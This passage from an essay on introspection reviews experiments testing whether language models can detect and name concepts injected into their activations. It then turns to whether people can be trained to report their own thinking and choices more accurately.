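Models reported noticing a change more often than they correctly identified it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama. Depending on where the concept was injected, Qwen reported detecting something in up to 54 per cent of its usable answers but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. For Llama, the figures were 32 and 13 per cent. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and that they name the right concept because the injection itself makes them more likely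 to talk about it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found a possible exception in Gemma-3-27B, one of six models they tested that handle pictures as well as text. It identified the concept in 35 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers made the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind. Its success rate also fell to 3 per cent when the picture showed an unrelated object.

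The meaning of a "yes" is less clear. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its activations. Models that had passed the original test often reported injections on these trials too, and could not reliably distinguish the prompts from injections when offered both as answers. The study could not test Claude because outsiders cannot access its activations. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* argues that even accurate reports would not be introspection, because a language model has no lasting self whose states it could report. That dispute is about what introspection is and leaves open how accurate the reports are. *Self-Interpretability*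 (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) got better results by planting preferences. The researchers trained GPT-4o on choices that followed random weights, without showing it the weights. The weights it later reported correlated at 0.54 with those that fitted its choices, and at 0.74 after training on correct reports about other choices.

### Can people learn to introspect better?

Titchener trained his observers at length, and they learned to describe their experience in the terms he favoured. Without an outside check on their reports, neither he nor they could tell whether training had made the reports more accurate or only more similar to each other.

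In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), the psychologist Adam Morris, who led the study of people's choices between homes and films, suggests that people miss much of their own thinking because they don't attend to it. His title refers to an experiment in which people counted the passes in a basketball video, and about half of them failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the players. They could easily have seen the gorilla if they had attended to it. When people fail to report a mental process, psychologists have often inferred that the process is inaccessible, but people would also fail to report an accessible process if they were attending to something else. If Morris is right, training people to direct their attention inwards should help them report processes that they now miss.

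Morris describes the existing evidence as indirect, and the idea may hold for some processes but not others. No amount of attention is likely to reveal how the brain picks out the sounds of speech, but someone comparing two flats might learn to notice that she keeps returning to the price.

Researchers can test this by comparing what people say about their choices with the weights that best fit those choices, without settling whether anyone has ever had an imageless thought. They would train one group to attend to how they choose, give another group the same amount of practice at choosing, and see whose reports were closer to the fitted weights. People might do better after training only because they had started to choose in a simpler way that is easier to describe, so the researchers would also need to check whether the choices themselves had changed.

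Training can also improve a score by teaching people facts. In 2015, Christopher Ring and colleagues gave people feedback about their heart rate, and their heartbeat counts became more accurate. The feedback had changed what they believed about their heart rate, which is enough to improve a count even if they feel their heartbeat no better than before. To show that she could feel her heart, a trained person would also have to count accurately when it was beating at a rate she didn't expect.
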